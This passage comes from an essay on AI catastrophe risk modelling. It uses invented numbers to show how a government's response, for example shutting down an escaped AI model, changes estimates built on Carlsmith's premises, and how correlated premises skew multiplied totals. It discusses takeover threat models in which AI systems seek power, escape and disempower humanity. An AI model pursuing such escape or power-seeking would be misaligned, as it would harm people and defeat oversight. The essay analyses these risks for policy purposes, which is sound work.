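The vertical bar means "given". P(C) is a marginal probability, which averages over good and bad responses. The two probabilities on the right are conditional, because each holds the response fixed.

The definition of G mustn't mention the outcome. If a "competent" response means one that prevents the catastrophe, P(C | G) is zero by definition and the formula is useless. A better definition is that officials hear about an escaped AI model within a day and can lawfully order any cloud company in the country to shut it down by the next day. An exercise could check whether officials meet that standard before any emergency.

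The probabilities Carlsmith gives his six premises multiply to a 5.1% risk of catastrophe. Suppose that a competent response is as likely as not (q = 0.5) and affects only the fifth premise, that the AI systems' power grows until nearly all of humanity has lost control. Carlsmith gives this premise 40%. Suppose its probability is 20% with a competent response and 60% without one, which still averages 40%. The 0.5, 20% and 60% are invented for this example.

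The risk of catastrophe is then 2.6% with a competent response and 7.7% without one. The average is still 5.1%, so the original total was right, but it didn't show that the risk is about three times as high when the government responds badly.

### When two steps depend on the same government

Now suppose the government also affects the fourth premise, that AI systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage. Carlsmith gives it a 65% probability. Say the probability is 40% with a competent response and 90% without one, which again averages 65%.

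| What the government affects | Risk with a competent response | Risk without one | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Fifth premise | 2.6% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Fourth and fifth premises | 1.6% | 10.7% | 6.1% |

The true risk is now 6.1%, but multiplying the averages still gives 5.1%. The error comes from the two linked premises. Their averages multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, but the chance that both come true is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08 with a competent response and 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54 without one, which averages to 0.31.

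If the fourth premise has come true, the government has probably responded badly. The chance of a bad response was 50% at the start, but it is 69% once AI systems have done that much damage (0.45 ÷ 0.65). The fifth premise therefore needs an estimate that gives more weight to bad government:

0.31 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.60 ≈ 0.48

Using 48% instead of 40% for the fifth premise gives the correct total of 6.1%.

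When two premises depend on the same response, multiplying their averages gives an error of q × (1 − q) × (the government's effect on one premise) × (its effect on the other). Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05, the difference between 0.31 and 0.26. The error disappears if the response is certain or affects only one premise. If competent government makes one premise less likely and the other more likely, the error changes sign, and multiplying the averages overstates the risk.

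None of this shows that Carlsmith's 5% was wrong, because each probability already assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the 40% should allow for a government that has failed once. But he warns that people may find it hard to imagine the earlier premises coming true, and may therefore treat the premises as less closely linked than they are. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models, by contrast, assume that their inputs are independent, and that modellers rarely justify this. They give the example of a model that is good at writing malicious software, which is probably also good at hiding it. Government failures are probably correlated too, since an agency without technical staff will be bad at both testing models and tracing escaped ones.

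A one-point error is small next to Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40%, but the error grows as more steps depend on the same government. If the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, also varied from 20% to 60%, the true risk in the example would be 8.4%.

### What a correct total still hides

Two modellers could disagree about the effect of government and still publish identical models, with the fourth premise at 65%, the fifth at 48% and a total of 6.1%. The first might believe the invented numbers above, while the second thinks 65% and 48% apply whatever officials do.

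They should disagree completely about whether to spend money on better government. The benefit of making a competent response more likely is:

increase in q × (P(C | not G) − P(C | G))

Raising q from 50% to 60% cuts the first modeller's risk estimate from 6.1% to 5.2% but leaves the second's unchanged. Estimating the six premises more carefully can't reveal this disagreement. To find it, somebody has to ask each modeller what the risk would be if they knew that the government would respond well.

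Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who argued with Tabarrok about regulation, has come close to answering that question. His team's *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) proposes "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China slow AI down together and check each other's data centres. In a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan. Under current conditions, he thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

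Kokotajlo gives no exact figure for the risk without the plan, so this example assumes 55%. The total risk is then 53% if the plan has a 5% chance of happening and 47% if it has a 20% chance. These totals are close together only because the plan is unlikely to happen. If it did happen, it would cut the risk by 40 points, so someone who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that governments hardly matter.

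### Forecasts that already count on government

Defenders of simpler models can fairly say that a good forecaster has already considered how governments will react. For example, in *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind this century at one in six, assuming that people would take the dangers more seriously as those dangers grew. Ord thought the risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as usual, so the lower estimate depends on efforts that people had not yet made.

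A low marginal estimate is therefore a poor reason to do less. A reader's comment on the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If engineers were sure they could deflect it, the chance of catastrophe would be about zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would cause the disaster.

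The same could happen with AI. In the example with two linked premises, suppose ministers see the 6.1% risk, decide it is tolerable and cut the budget, which lowers the chance of a competent response from 50% to 20%. The risk then rises to 8.9%, so the original forecast is no longer correct because ministers acted on it.

The reader who proposed the asteroid example thinks AI is harder to deal with than asteroids. AI wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway, so nobody can say what the risk would be if people did nothing about it. But a policymaker doesn't need that baseline to compare two responses that could really happen, such as current law and current law plus a power to shut down escaped models.

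The comparison still has to show what the government causes. Countries with competent governments may also tend to have careful AI companies, and the companies may be the reason the risk is low. In a later update to the book, Ord makes a related distinction between reducing a risk and learning that it was always lower than people thought. Efforts to limit climate change lowered emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the risk. Scientists also found evidence that the temperature will respond less strongly to emissions than they had feared, but that part of the risk had always been lower than they thought. If the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe falls next year, governments may have reduced the risk, or researchers may have learned that AI is easier to control than they expected.

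### When AI moves faster than officials

If AI systems start to improve AI faster and faster, a process called an intelligence explosion, governments may have no time to respond. Alexander (2026) worries in *Introducing Plan A* that this could take the world from roughly normal to under a superintelligent system's control within a year or two, and writes that even a quick and competent government would struggle to respond in that time. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

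If they are right, the risk is about the same with or without the emergency response. The response then fails the first of the three questions, and a modeller can leave it out. News of the Medicare breach took three months to reach Australia's prime minister, which gives some support to their view.

But the argument covers only what governments do after the explosion begins. Earlier action could affect how fast it goes, or whether it happens. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) arranges strategies by how much political will they need. Strong international cooperation would give ten years for safety work, and action by the US government alone would give one to three. A leading company acting without government would have only its lead of two to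 nine months over competitors. These are judgements about what governments could achieve, and no government has yet gained that much time. But they show that a model that treats the speed of AI as fixed may already rest on the assumption that governments will do nothing to change it.

Officials can also make some decisions quickly if they have prepared for them. Carlsmith notes that a product recall can happen fast, even though research and legislation are slow.

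A modeller who is unsure how fast AI will move can include that uncertainty in the model. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI will move too fast for any response to help. The competent response that cut the risk by about 9 points in the earlier example would then cut it by about 2.7 points on average, which is still more than half of Carlsmith's original total.

### When nobody knows which way the effect runs

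Building a stronger state can also make AI more dangerous, as the evidence on capacity suggested, so its overall effect could be good or bad. Leaving government out of a risk model because of this uncertainty gives the same result as assuming that the good and bad effects cancel exactly, which is very unlikely.

A quick response to an escaped model almost certainly helps, but building the capacity for it may do harm. To include both effects in the example, suppose that a capable government buys AI for its army. The second premise, strong incentives to build these systems, is then 95% likely with a capable government and 65% likely without one, which averages to Carlsmith's 80%. The risk is 1.9% with a capable government and 8.7% without, so the benefit of capable government falls from about 9 points to 7. The total risk is 5.3%, close to the original 5.1%, because the two errors nearly cancel,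 so a modeller who checked only the total would think that government didn't matter.

In this example, government capacity would have to make the first two premises together almost seven times as likely to cancel out its benefits. That threshold is high because the invented numbers give capacity large protective effects. If capacity lowered the probability of only the fifth premise, making the first two together three times as likely would be enough.

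A bigger gap in the example is that Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, such as a dictator who uses it to stay in power forever. A strong government can help prevent the AI takeovers that the model does cover, so adding government to such a model will make strong states look safer than they are. Concentration of power needs its own estimates of P(C | G) and P(C | not G), and P(C | G) may be higher where courts can't restrain the government.

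### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has good grounds for any particular probability of AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no theory like the physics astronomers use to estimate the probability of asteroid strikes. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

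A forecaster's track record is also little help in judging estimates of very unlikely risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. That forecaster could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to reliably tell the two apart by their Brier scores. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

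Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, replies that probabilities still help people find out why they disagree. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, thinks one important reason estimates differ is that forecasters disagree about whether governments will intervene. That is a good argument for asking about the government's response separately, since two people who both say 5% may have entirely different reasons.

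Such numbers can easily be inconsistent, as one of Hickman's examples shows. Someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at about one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, they would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand is already a one-in-100,000 risk, ten times the original estimate. Splitting the risk with the formula reveals this kind of mistake, though it can't show which of the numbers to change.

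The split can also be useful when the total is badly wrong. In the example with two linked premises, a competent response cuts the risk to about a seventh of its level without one. If the probability given to the first premise is ten times too high, correcting it lowers both risks tenfold and leaves the ratio unchanged. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that two models may give very different figures for yearly damage but rank two safeguards in the same order, and that the shared ranking may matter more for decisions than the figures do.

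But the ratio is a guess too, and a ranking doesn't show whether the best option's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A better shutdown procedure has few drawbacks, so a government can adopt it without knowing whether the risk is 10% or 0.01%. A ban on advanced AI would give up large benefits, so its supporters need to show that the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the policies that would sacrifice the most. But as another reader of their essay pointed out, the same doubt applies to their own confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

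titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that nobody knows how society will react to future AI. This makes P(C) less reliable, but q is probably easier to study than the rest of the formula. Researchers can't test a superintelligent system that doesn't exist. They can telephone a ministry at night and time how long it takes to find somebody with the authority to act.

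### What a modeller can safely leave out

Government is one of several factors a risk model could include. AI companies' safety teams also change the outcome, differ between companies and affect several steps at once. A modeller who includes every factor that matters will have dozens of links to estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates can be so uncertain that adding them doesn't improve the model.

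A modeller can quickly check whether government matters by setting q to 0, then to 1, and comparing the results. In the example with two linked premises, the risk falls from 10.7% to 1.6%. Both figures are within Carlsmith's 1–40% range, so a modeller who only needs a rough estimate of the danger could reasonably leave government out and mention it as one more source of uncertainty. But a model without government can't be used to decide whether to fund an emergency response.

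The check works only if the modeller has some idea of how government affects each premise. If even experts don't know, it may be better to describe a few cases in words than to add a number. It still helps to state the model's assumptions, such as "regulators remain about as effective as they are today", so that readers can tell when the estimate is out of date.

### Forecasting and choosing

A risk model built for one question can mislead when used for another. Jackson and colleagues distinguish between asking whether an AI system has crossed a risk limit, which calls for cautious assumptions, and asking which safeguards work best, which calls for an accurate account of how each one interrupts the harm. Government needs to be modeled differently for each question.

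| Question | How to treat the government's response |
|---|---|
| How likely is a catastrophe by 2040? | Average over the likely responses, and allow for steps that depend on the same government |
| Is this AI system safe enough to release? | Assume a weak response, unless officials have shown that they can do better |
| Which of two reforms should a government fund? | Estimate the risk under each, including any harm it could do |
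| Is an international deal worth pursuing? | Estimate the risk with and without it, and separately the chance of getting it |

The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, but the team calls *AI 2040* a recommendation. Alexander explains that *AI 2040* assumes America makes only good decisions while other countries behave as they normally would. In the formula, this sets q to 1 for the American government alone. That assumption is reasonable for finding out what good policy could achieve, but it would be terrible for forecasting.

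A reader of *AI 2040* objected that it leaves its political assumptions unstated. It assumes that by 2028 American leaders will see AI much as AI safety researchers do, and it doesn't consider that the government might take over the AI companies. These assumptions hardly affect the plan's value if governments carry it out, but they strongly affect whether governments will. If adopting the plan would cut the risk by 40 percentage points, as in the earlier calculation, a campaign that raised its chance of adoption from 5% to 10% would cut the total risk by 2 percentage points.
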